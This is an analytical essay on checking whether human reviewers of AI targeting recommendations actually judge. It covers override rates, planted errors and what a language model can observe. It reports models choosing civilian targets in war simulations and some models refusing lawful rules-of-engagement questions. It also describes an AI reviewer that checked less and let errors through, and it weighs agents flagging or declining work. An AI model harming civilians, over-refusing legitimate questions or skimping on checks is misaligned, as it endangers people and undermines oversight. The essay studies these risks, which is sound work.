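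Feedback may be the most important difference between programmers and targeting reviewers. A programmer who approves a harmful command often discovers the damage quickly and becomes more suspicious, but a targeting reviewer may never learn that the man in the destroyed house was a taxi driver. At Lavender's reported error rate of about 10 percent, an officer approving 50 names a day would have approved about five by mistake. The officer could have kept believing that the machine was almost always right unless someone later identified those mistakes, or the military planted known errors and told reviewers which ones they had missed.

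## Which signals show that a reviewer is judging?

Nobody can observe a reviewer's thinking directly, so anyone checking whether an approval is real has to rely on traces, such as how long a file stayed open or how often the reviewer says no. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists traces that an organisation could collect from people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little direction. The list includes review time, override rates (the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects or changes), requests for more evidence, and planted errors. The paper also suggests asking reviewers what their decisions rest on. It is a position paper that argues for these measures from earlier research without testing them, and it is not about targeting.

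Nearly all of these signals can make a careful reviewer look careless or a careless one look careful, but some are much more informative than others.

### Telling good from bad, and leaning towards yes

The number of recommendations a reviewer refuses depends both on how well they can tell bad recommendations from good ones and on how inclined they are to approve. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

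Imagine that every file arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Bad files usually arouse more than good ones, but some good files look odd and some bad ones look fine. The reviewer refuses when the suspicion passes a certain level. In the theory, that level is the criterion, and the distance between the typical good file and the typical bad one is the reviewer's sensitivity. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of file, then:

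sensitivity = z(share of bad files refused) − z(share of good files refused)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 1 percent becomes −2.33.

A hypothetical reviewer who refuses 80 percent of bad files and 1 percent of good ones has a sensitivity of 3.17. If the reviewer keeps the same sensitivity but wants stronger grounds before refusing, and so refuses only 0.1 percent of good files, they will catch 53 percent of the bad ones. If they refuse only 0.01 percent of good files, they will catch 29 percent. On the refusal test, the gap between the refusal rates for bad and good files has shrunk from 79 percentage points to 29, although the reviewer is just as able to tell them apart.

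*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. The studies compared searches where about half the images held a target with searches where few did, most often 2 to 5 percent. When targets were rare, people leaned much more strongly towards answering that nothing was there, but their ability to tell images with a target from images without one did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the pooled estimate of the shift may be too high, but its direction was very consistent.

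A reviewer who has drifted into approving nearly everything may therefore still pass a skills exam. Feedback doesn't necessarily correct the drift. The shift towards "nothing there" was larger in studies that told people after every answer whether they were right, probably because almost all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Telling military reviewers how each approved strike turned out might similarly make them quicker to approve the next one if nearly all the earlier approvals had been correct.

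### Review time

Review time measures how long the reviewer had the file open before deciding. Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking at how it changes, and would worry if reviews became shorter while the approval rate stayed the same, or if complicated cases took no longer than simple ones. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds each on an isolated radar station and a flat in an apartment block is probably not weighing the risk to the neighbours.

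Reviewers can get faster without becoming careless, because they learn where to find things on a screen and, after checking thirty similar launchers, which features matter. A careless reviewer can also record a long review time by leaving a file open while answering messages. Software could track scrolling or eye movements too, but a tired person can scroll through a page without taking it in.

A fall in review time can still be a real symptom. In the account of visual search that Caruso and colleagues describe, people have one threshold for deciding they have found something and another for giving up. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of how to organise cancer screening, also mentions a simpler mechanism, in which people who keep giving the same answer get into the habit of making the same movement and press the key for "absent" too soon.

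A reviewer who checks less can let errors through even if their standards stay the same. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which a reviewer that overrated the writer of a set of business briefs checked less of each one, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. The reviewer was an AI model whose instructions put a price on checking, so the result shows how errors can get through but is weaker evidence of what an officer would do.

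### Override rate

The override rate seems to be the most direct evidence of independence, since a reviewer who sometimes says no is evidently able to refuse. Its value as evidence depends on how often the machine is wrong.

Consider an illustrative case. The software's recommendations are 97 percent correct. A careful reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the good recommendations, while a careless reviewer approves everything. The share that the careful reviewer approves is:

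0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.966

The careful reviewer thus approves 96.6 percent of recommendations. The chance of 20 approvals in a row is 0.966^20, or about one half, and the chance of 100 in a row is about 3 percent.

Now suppose the software improves to 99.5 percent correct, and the careful reviewer still catches 80 percent of the errors but wrongly rejects only 0.1 percent of good recommendations.

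| Illustrative case | Share approved | Chance of 20 straight approvals | Chance of 100 straight approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful reviewer, software 97% correct | 96.6% | 50% | 3% |
| Careful reviewer, software 99.5% correct | 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
| Careless reviewer, either software | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An observer can learn less about a reviewer from the override rate when the software is better. Suppose the observer initially thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be careful or careless. After 100 straight approvals, the observer should put the chance that the reviewer is careful at about 3 percent with the weaker software and about 38 percent with the better software.

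These calculations assume that errors occur independently. In targeting, they may cluster, because one outdated map can put errors in thirty files for the same district. The long stretches between clusters would contain no errors, so a long run of approvals would be even weaker evidence of carelessness.

*Counting the Bandages* contains a small example of a careful reviewer with no overrides. In one test, the AI reviewer knew nothing about the writer and checked every line of all 20 drafts. It corrected nothing because the drafts had no errors.

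A careless reviewer can also have a respectable override rate. In 1,000 recommendations from the software that is right 97 percent of the time, 30 are bad. The careful reviewer refuses about 34 recommendations and catches 24 of the bad ones. Someone who refused 34 at random would catch about one on average. Their override rates are the same, so the observer has to check which recommendations each reviewer refused. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate isn't proof of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the statistics.

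*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the use of AI to write and test software, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. The comparison also helps interpret a falling override rate, which could mean that the reviewer has become more compliant or that a software update has reduced the machine's errors.

Somebody has to measure the machine's error rate without relying on the reviewers, and a commander who attributes a lack of refusals to good software can be asked for that evidence. *Counting the Bandages* offers a rule of thumb for testing claims that a task needs no review: check about 3 ÷ q cases and find no errors, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. For a limit of 1 percent, that means about 300 independently checked recommendations without an error.

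### Requests for more evidence

A reviewer may ask for fresh imagery, open the original recording or call the analyst who wrote the summary. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers do this more when the stakes are higher, arguing that "a reviewer who stops asking questions has likely stopped reviewing". Other researchers had already studied most of the signals in the inventory, but this suggestion is their own.

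Requests for more evidence come closer than review time to what the refusal test requires. Evidence can hardly affect a decision if the reviewer never looks at it, and at Minab a recent photograph would have contradicted the file. But a careful reviewer may have nothing to ask for if the file already holds yesterday's video and two independent reports. Reviewers may also stop asking because they have learned that every drone is busy and that answers arrive after the deadline, so a lack of requests may reflect a shortage of drones.

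A careless reviewer can appear to be judging by asking for things that make no difference to the decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects. The officers in Gaza who reportedly listened for a male voice were also running a generic check.

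Recording what a reviewer could have learned from each request is therefore more useful than counting requests. For example, a reviewer needs a new satellite photograph to see what has changed since the last one, because zooming in on the old one won't show it. Timing matters too, because a reviewer who asks for new imagery but approves the strike before it arrives did not need it to decide.

### Stated reasons

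A reviewer can also be asked to explain a decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" A good answer from a military reviewer might be that a school bus in the target's yard would change the decision, or that the case depends on one phone still belonging to the same man.

Many systems record little of this. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) notes that an audit log may show that something happened without showing why a person approved it. The log may not even distinguish someone who declined to decide from someone who ran out of time. CHAP is a common format for recording work that people share with AI agents. It stores each override with the exact change and the reason for it, and lets a person sign an approval so that they can't later deny having given it. The signature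 isn't evidence that the person thought about the decision.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If only refusals need an explanation, a tired reviewer can save effort by approving.

Some excellent reviewers will do badly if judged by their written reasons. An experienced imagery analyst may see at once that a vehicle doesn't look like a launcher but struggle to say why, and under pressure may write only "confirmed". A careless reviewer can paste the same sentence into every file, or have a language model write a thoughtful paragraph from the summary. An auditor could look for identical wording across files, and for reasons that mention details found in the evidence but not in the summary, though a language model with access to the evidence could supply those details too.

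A judgment is harder to fake when the reviewer makes it before seeing the machine's answer. The inventory's term for this is pre-commitment. The reviewer looks at the image, writes down what it shows, and only then sees the yellow box and its label. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record to compare with the machine's recommendation.

Pre-commitment doesn't show that a reviewer is judging if the software sends only files it has labeled as targets, because the reviewer can write "target" every time without looking and always agree with the machine. Comparing their answers is informative only when the queue also contains ordinary trucks and houses that the software did not recommend. Reviewing these extra files and forming an independent view of each one takes time, which offsets some of the speed the software was supposed to provide.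 A headquarters could limit the delay by doing this for only a random sample.

### Planted errors

An organisation can plant an error instead of waiting for the machine to make one. It inserts a recommendation it knows to be wrong and sees what the reviewer does. Anthropic used this method when it found that most of its paid testers approved a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues call planted items canaries and treat a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgment.

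In the illustrative case, the careful reviewer misses 20 percent of errors. If planted errors are as hard to catch as ordinary ones, the chance of missing three in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. The careless reviewer always misses all three. Missing three planted errors is stronger evidence of carelessness than 100 straight approvals of ordinary recommendations, which a careful reviewer produces about 3 percent of the time. Equally strong evidence would take about 140 straight approvals with software that is right 97 percent of the time, and more than 960 with software that is right 99.5 percent of the time. The planted-error test works equally well with both, because it doesn't depend on how often the software is wrong.

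The result depends on what "careful" means. A reviewer who catches half of all errors is far from careless but would miss three in a row one time in eight. A reviewer who refuses every recommendation would catch every error, so the organisation also needs to track refusals of good recommendations.

### Fake bombs in airport baggage

Airports have planted errors for decades. At many of them, the X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image.

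*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. The machines were set to insert a fake in 2.9 percent of bag images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and the researchers could compare the two sets of results.

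Screeners who found more of the fake images also did better in the covert tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This evidence is valuable because research on overseeing AI rarely includes such a comparison. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled studies in the field for using artificial tasks and proxy measures.

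The screeners, though, caught a larger share of the fake images than the 79 percent of items they caught in the covert tests. A score of 90 percent on planted images therefore does not mean that a screener would stop 90 percent of real weapons. The scores also rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year, so a screener could see the same fake bomb many times.

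Ranking individual screeners took many tests. In the early periods, about 100 fake images per person were enough for a modest standard of reliability, but by the end, when most scores had bunched near the top, it took 189. The researchers recommend a stricter standard when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and meeting it took 214 images on average. The three planted errors in the illustrative case are enough to separate somebody who catches 80 percent of errors from somebody who catches none, but separating 80 percent from 85 percent takes far more.

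In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic. Sometimes the software had pushed a weapon through the heel of a shoe or laid a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for loose objects in a tray and 8 percent for closed bags, so the airport could avoid much of the problem by choosing better places for its fakes. The researchers warn that screeners may start searching for signs of fakery instead of weapons, which would harm security as well as measurement.

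The planted images have also shown that screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, in a study described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research. Real threats are too rare to have shown this decline.

### False targets in a real war

If an airport screener misses a fake bomb planted as a test, a harmless bag goes onto the plane. In targeting, a reviewer who misses a planted error has approved a strike on something that should not be struck. The software may then send out the fire orders at once, so a planted file would need a barrier that keeps it from reaching a weapon, even if someone copies it into another system, exports it to an ally or restores it from a backup.

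A planted file can also mislead people who never approve strikes. Analysts might count the fake launcher in an estimate of enemy strength, or send a drone to look for it. The wrong label at Minab remained for years, and a military that deliberately added such labels would have to be much better at removing them.

A safer arrangement would hold every approval briefly and withdraw approvals of planted cases during the pause. Another would replay old cases with known outcomes on a system that isn't connected to weapons. Reviewers would probably recognise a replay, and people tend to try harder when they know they are being tested, so passing would be limited evidence of how they review on the fourth night of a campaign. Failing despite that extra effort would still be clear evidence that a reviewer isn't exercising real judgment.

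War also leaves little time to collect results. If errors were planted at the airport's rate, a reviewer who handles 100 files a day would see about three planted errors a day. Reaching 100 would take more than a month, nearly as long as the 38 days of strikes in Iran. A unit of 40 reviewers would produce about 116 results on the first day, so commanders could learn quickly whether the unit was catching errors, but they would need much longer to learn how its members compared.

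Realistic errors are harder to plant in a targeting file than in an airport screening test. Errors that are easy to invent, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof, are also easy to catch. The mistake in the Minab file could not be detected from the file alone. To reproduce it, a test designer would have to create a consistent false record of a real building and leave the true photographs where a diligent reviewer could find them. Such a record would test reviewers much better, but it would also be much more dangerous to leave in a targeting database.

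Planting fake errors also changes how reviewers behave. It makes errors less rare, which should make reviewers readier to refuse, but the evidence that this works as a remedy is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier attempt to help people find rare targets tried seven methods, and only one worked. That method alternated short bursts with many targets and feedback with longer stretches without feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine has told them that it contains no fake.

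Auditing real approvals avoids the danger of false targets. A second team, with more time and other sources, re-examines a random sample of approved files. With the 97 percent software, 300 approvals from the careful reviewer would contain about two bad targets on average, and 300 from the careless reviewer would contain nine. With the 99.5 percent software, the averages fall to 0.3 and 1.5, and the auditors would need about six times as many files to see the same difference. They would also have to find errors that the first reviewer missed, perhaps working from the same faulty intelligence. Auditing before the strike may save lives, and it avoids the risk that the strike leaves little to photograph.

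### When reviewers and commanders adapt

All of these figures change once people know that somebody is using them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that their own inventory is subject to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a headquarters demands three minutes per file, reviewers will keep files open for three minutes. If it expects some refusals, they can refuse the least important targets, since nobody will contest those decisions. If it requires a second source for every approval, many reviewers will click on one without necessarily reading it.

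Commanders can adapt too, and they have better tools for it. A commander who must show an override rate of 3 percent could have analysts add a few clearly bad recommendations for reviewers to reject. A commander who controls the planted errors could choose obvious ones or schedule them for the quiet shift. The people who run the tests therefore need some independence from anyone whose results depend on the tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends similar independence for reviewers.

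Developers often train language models on signs of human approval. If they counted a tired reviewer's clicks as success, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and give no example of it happening.

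Faking several signals at once is difficult, especially if reviewers don't know which files someone will audit. But the more signals an organisation collects, the closer it comes to constant surveillance of its staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and note that managers could reuse the data to judge people's performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake images. In *Airport security contradictions* (2018), an observational study of security staff at work, the sociologist Chiara Bassetti describes how threat image projection had unplanned effects that could escalate workers' resistance. According to a book on American airport security quoted in Inside Higher Ed, regular testing leads to "some on-the-job paranoia" among officers.

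A log showing that a lieutenant spent 20 seconds on a file could become evidence in an investigation, even though it doesn't record that a general set the pace. Military reviewers who expect this may write reasons that protect themselves, request evidence they don't need, and stop admitting doubts. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes collecting near-miss reports, data on how often reviewers refer cases to a superior, and evidence of whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. These show whether the organisation lets people refuse, but near-miss reports depend on staff volunteering their own mistakes, and few will do that if the last person who did was punished.

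An organisation can reduce this drawback by publishing results for units instead of individuals, and by separating the tests from promotion and discipline. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. A reviewer who expects a break after missing a planted error has less reason to spend the shift hunting for them.

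## What can the model itself see?

Most of the signals that could reveal a careless reviewer are logged, but they seldom appear in the text a language model receives. If a reviewer closes a file after eight seconds and the model's input doesn't include that fact, it can't affect the model's output, however capable the model is.

### The model, the developer and the deployer

The model handling one call, the developer monitoring many calls and the deployer running the consoles each have different information. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates the last two similarly, using the European Union's term "provider" for the developer. In their account, the deployer sets up a system, runs it, inspects the results and adjusts it, all during the longer period in which the provider maintains and updates the model. The developer can therefore change the model at any time, but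 it isn't in the headquarters where people approve strikes.

| Signal | Model within one call | Developer, across many calls | Deployer, from its own logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review time | No, because the call ends before the review starts | At best a rough guess from the gaps between calls | Yes, if the console records when a file opens and closes |
| Overrides | Only if the software reports an earlier decision | Only if the deployer sends decisions back | Yes |
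| Requests for evidence | Only those in its input | Only those that go through its models | Yes, except for phone calls and conversations |
| Stated reasons | Only if someone includes them in the input | Only if they appear in calls it can read | Yes, if the console asks for them |
| Planted errors | No, unless someone says which file is false and what the reviewer did | Only in tests it runs with the deployer | Yes, if it planted them |

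The developer's column applies only if the company can read the calls, which depends on its contract and on the network the military uses.

In its experiment with dangerous commands, Anthropic was in effect both developer and deployer, because it makes Claude Code, the program in which the testers approved the commands. A company that supplies only the language model for a platform like Maven would find it harder to test reviewers, because it doesn't control the screen on which they approve targets.

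The deployer can see far more than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose from finding out that its approvals are a formality. It may decide not to record when someone opens a file, and then nobody has that information.

### Why a single call shows so little

In a hypothetical case, an analyst is assessing a warehouse as a possible target. The software sends a language model twelve intercepted messages with an instruction to summarise them in three sentences. The model returns the summary, and the call ends. The software then adds the summary to the target file, and a lawyer and a weaponeer contribute their parts. Two hours later, the file goes to a commander, who may or may not read it.

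The model's input was the same twelve messages in either case. Any warning in its summary therefore can't depend on whether the commander later spends half an hour on the file or four seconds. In symbols, for a given input:

P(warning | real review) = P(warning | nominal approval)

A model that attached a warning to one summary in ten would do so equally often for careful and careless commanders. A more capable model might write a much better summary, but it still couldn't tell careful commanders from careless ones, because it writes the summary before the review happens.

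The model's input can contain clues about working conditions, though. If the standing instructions require fifteen-word summaries because reviewers have 20 seconds per file, the model has good evidence that time is short. But that evidence applies to the headquarters as a whole, so the model can't use it to tell an officer who still checks from those who have given up.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows what people will do with its output or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version says that a model in an application built by a customer "has no way of knowing" whether a separate end user exists, or how its messages relate to what that user does or sees (OpenAI, 2025).

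The model may also be given only a small part of the work, with no sign that it involves a strike. Someone who wants forty vehicles ranked by how recently they moved could be planning an attack, a traffic study or the maintenance of their own trucks. A deployer might divide the work this way without intending to hide anything, because small tasks are easier to test and to reassign to another model.

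Dividing the work also makes "a human is in the loop" a vague statement. Baum and Laux point out that the label depends on which process one means, and give the example of a car that chooses its own route but needs the driver to confirm every lane change. In the warehouse case, a person has to approve the strike but not the summary. Even a true statement that a human is in the loop may therefore not show whether anyone will compare the model's summary with the twelve messages.

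The statement could also be false. If the instructions say that a qualified officer reviews every output, the model has no way to check. OpenAI's Spec notes that customers who build applications can send the model any sequence of messages, including replies the model never wrote. Software could therefore present a long discussion in which an officer questions the choice of target and receives careful answers, although no such discussion took place. The message labels don't show whether a person wrote a message either. They indicate how much authority an instruction has, and OpenAI describes the "user" label as both input from people and a catch-all for other data.

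### What a signed approval proves

A digital signature could solve part of this problem. When the reviewer approves a file, the console computes a short fingerprint of the file and the decision, and the reviewer's identity card signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this card signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

A language model can't verify a signature just by reading it. It would need a program to do the calculation and a trustworthy copy of the public key, and both would normally come from the deployer. A deployer that wanted to mislead the model could supply a program that always returns "valid". The check would be harder to fake if the developer or an outside body controlled it.

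Even a valid signature proves only that someone with the card and its code pressed the button. Baum and Laux compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. They count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it becomes, but say that having a human in that position isn't enough for effective oversight.

They also observe that two people in the same position may think quite differently, one judging independently of the machine and the other seeing the case as the machine presents it. A signature records the signer's position but not their thinking. The officers in Gaza who reportedly listened for a male voice could have given a valid signature for every approval.

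The console could sign a fuller record that includes how long the file was open, the sources the reviewer consulted and the reasons they gave. If the software passed this record to the model, the model would have much the same clues as the deployer, with the same weaknesses. The signature would protect the record from later changes but not from mistakes made when the record was created.

### When approvals come back to the model

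A model has more evidence when it works as an agent through a whole shift. Suppose it prepares 60 target files, and the software reports each decision and its time back to the model. If the files are three pages long and the approvals arrive six seconds apart, the model could point this out in its next message. As with any short review time, the pattern could still have an innocent explanation.

The agent's own warnings give it a better clue. Suppose it warns on ten of the 60 files that the newest photograph is more than six months old, and the reviewer approves those ten as readily as the rest. If a careful reviewer would question or refuse half of the files with such a warning, the chance that they would approve all ten without question is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. This is a small version of the refusal test, because it compares decisions on files with and without a known problem.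 But the calculation treats the ten decisions as independent, and a reviewer who had already obtained new photographs of the whole district could sensibly ignore all ten warnings.

An agent should not try to improve this test by inserting errors of its own; any planted errors have to come from the deployer. An agent that plants errors could create false targets, and OpenAI's Spec lists deception among the high-risk activities it prohibits unless the model's instructions explicitly authorise them.

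The agent also has access only to the earlier decisions that the software resends with each call. According to the same Spec, OpenAI shortens ChatGPT conversations that grow too long, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. A military agent set up in a similar way might have the last few dozen approvals but not those from the start of the shift, when the reviewer was fresh, so it couldn't show that the reviewer had sped up. If the deployer starts a new conversation for every target, the agent has no earlier approvals to compare.

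### Can a model judge the person it is talking to?

A reviewer who discusses a file with a chatbot gives it even more evidence. They might ask how old the imagery is, or type only "good to go?" The closest research is *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 77 people from two universities used a chatbot to rank survival equipment for the moon or a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had set up the chatbot to make plausible mistakes, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend them if anyone objected. They measured overreliance by how far the mistakes affected people's final answers.

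A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers used software to group similar stretches of behaviour, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and looked for groups that went with high or low overreliance. In the trip-planning task, people who relied too much on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs, while more careful people did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. Careful participants also tended to read the whole task before starting. In the ranking task, overreliant people switched back to the chatbot's answer for almost every item.

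These results suggest that software can pick up traces of overreliance while people work, and the researchers hope this will lead to detection in real time. However, of the 54 patterns that passed their reliability checks, 36 had no significant link with either high or low overreliance. The traces also come from mouse and keyboard activity, almost none of which reaches a chatbot. It gets the typed message, with no sign of whether the person read its last reply before pasting it. No language model estimated overreliance in the study, so it doesn't show how well one could.

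The typed messages did differ in places. One careful participant asked the chatbot what conditions on the moon were like and how each item might be useful, then worked out a ranking alone. Another, who relied heavily on the chatbot, asked it for the finished order, discussed some controversial points with it and copied the result. A model might learn to distinguish requests for facts from requests for a verdict.

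Discussing controversial points with a model may not show that a person is exercising judgment. Liu and colleagues describe a group of overreliant participants who paused, seemed to hesitate, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted its answer. The group was small, with nine people in one task, but their questions would have looked like scrutiny to the chatbot. Even a reviewer who is thinking hard gains no independent information by asking the model whether it is sure about the launcher.

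A deployer could record mouse movements on its own consoles and feed them to a model, but the model would then be analyzing the deployer's logs, which it couldn't get without the deployer's help.

### What a model could do with a suspicion

If the clues give an agent fairly good evidence that its reviewer has stopped reading, the agent could ask for the reviewer's reasons, show evidence against the choice of target, report its doubt to someone, or decline to continue.

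Asking a reviewer for reasons takes little effort and is occasionally revealing. If the reviewer's explanation repeats the summary word for word, the model can ask which photograph they looked at. But frequent questions lose their effect. OpenAI's Spec warns that too many confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", and many of these approvals became a formality in this way.

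The model can show evidence against striking the target without first suspecting any reviewer of carelessness. It could begin every summary with the date of the newest image and the most likely innocent explanation for what it shows. This would help careful reviewers as much as careless ones, and no reviewer would have to feel accused. I expect a reviewer who reads nothing would skip this too, but one who reads only the first line would see the most useful one.

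Sending a flag to a supervisor or a legal officer makes more sense than sending it to the reviewer, because a tired reviewer is a poor judge of their own fatigue. But only the deployer can create that channel, and the supervisor may be the person who set the pace of review.

Declining is the strongest response, but its effect depends on the model's role. In the warehouse case, a model that refuses to summarise the messages doesn't stop the strike. The commander may go ahead without the summary and any doubts it would have included. An agent that sends the fire orders itself can stop more by declining, at least until the headquarters replaces it with another model.

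### What the published rules say

The red lines in OpenAI's published Spec, which include never facilitating war crimes, apply "across all deployments of our models", so on their face they cover models that the company supplies to governments. Another passage says that the models OpenAI deploys publicly should comply with the Spec, but allows that models without the usual restrictions can be useful for safety testing. A model on a classified network is hardly a public deployment, so it is less clear that all of the Spec's detailed rules apply there.

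The red line on war crimes also doesn't settle what a model should do when approval is a formality. A commander who approves a strike on a real missile launcher without reading the file has probably hit a lawful target, and a model that processed one fragment of the case usually can't tell this strike from an unlawful one.

Under the Spec, a model with doubts short of a red line may politely push back but should respect the user's final decision. The Spec also rules out acting as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. A model that followed these rules could tell the reviewer that the photograph is old, but it couldn't send the file to a journalist or the Red Cross on its own initiative. OpenAI itself keeps more freedom. It uses automated monitoring to look for violations of its usage policies, and after human review it may refer cases to law enforcement if they involve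 an imminent threat of serious physical harm, though this arrangement makes little sense when the customer is the state.

OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance for models that must use good judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged. Under a new section, the model should support human oversight and flag disagreements and any evidence that the oversight is compromised. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it seems a fair example of compromised oversight, although the section appears to be mainly about people's control over the model itself.

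The new version also gives an example that would apply fairly well to targeting. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying if the payee's bank details have changed. The agent doesn't have to know whether the user is paying attention, because the reason to stop is in the data. A targeting model could similarly stop if the newest image in a file showed a fence and a sports field that the old description didn't mention, but only if the software had given it the image.

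A headquarters annoyed by such interruptions might be able to switch some of them off. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from a level nobody can override to one users can explicitly override, though the practical difference may be small.

Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. In its own tests of how well models follow the Spec, OpenAI reports overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. A rule that a model follows in most test scenarios may be enough for an email assistant, but it is a weak safeguard if people rely on it to stop a strike.

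Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. The Decoder reports that it applies to the regular, publicly available Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It may therefore not apply to a version built for a military customer.

### What two military benchmarks measure

Benchmarks could in principle show whether a model notices a careless reviewer, but two designed for military use measure other things. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the American law-of-war manual, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. One question describes a target whose destruction will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits the attack. The right answer combines the rule of proportionality with the duty to take feasible precautions.

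GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with an average of 95.4 percent across the categories, and Mistral 7B came last with 81.1 percent. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026. A high score shows that a model can pick out the correct rule when given the facts and the options, but not that it would notice if the unit in the question had taken no precautions.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models' choices rather than their knowledge. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as nations in 90 simulated crises, and the study used four measures of how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets and how many civilian casualties they accepted. All three models attacked civilian objects in some simulations, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted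 more harm as a crisis went on. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Drinkall cites the erosion of human deliberation as one of the risks that justify building such a benchmark, but none of the four measures captures it, because the simulations score what the models choose. ARMOR scores only right answers and refusals. Neither benchmark measures the quality of a reviewer or tests whether a model can tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. To test that, researchers would need records of real review sessions in which planted errors had already shown who was paying attention.

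Drinkall's results also make it harder to regard the model as the responsible party. A model that readily treats its reviewer's approval as suspect may itself judge targets poorly.

### False alarms and missed formalities

ARMOR does contain useful evidence about false alarms. Johns and colleagues found few refusals, but they tended to concentrate in high-stakes questions, such as when a unit may open fire or how it must treat detainees. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about weapons control, apparently because words like "engage" and "hostile intent" set off their safety training, even though the questions only asked what the rules were. A model that reacts this way in a real headquarters could withhold an answer from a unit under attack.

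Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure. This is reasonable because all their questions have a lawful answer, but it means the benchmark has no case in which refusing would be right. A developer who trained a model to do well on it would have no reason to preserve justified objections.

Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of mistake trade off. Suppose an agent flags 60 percent of nominal approvals and 5 percent of real ones, which is probably generous. The results for 1,000 approvals depend heavily on how common nominal approval is:

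| Nominal approvals in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Nominal approvals missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 20% | 8 |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 75% | 80 |
| 800 | 480 | 10 | 98% | 320 |

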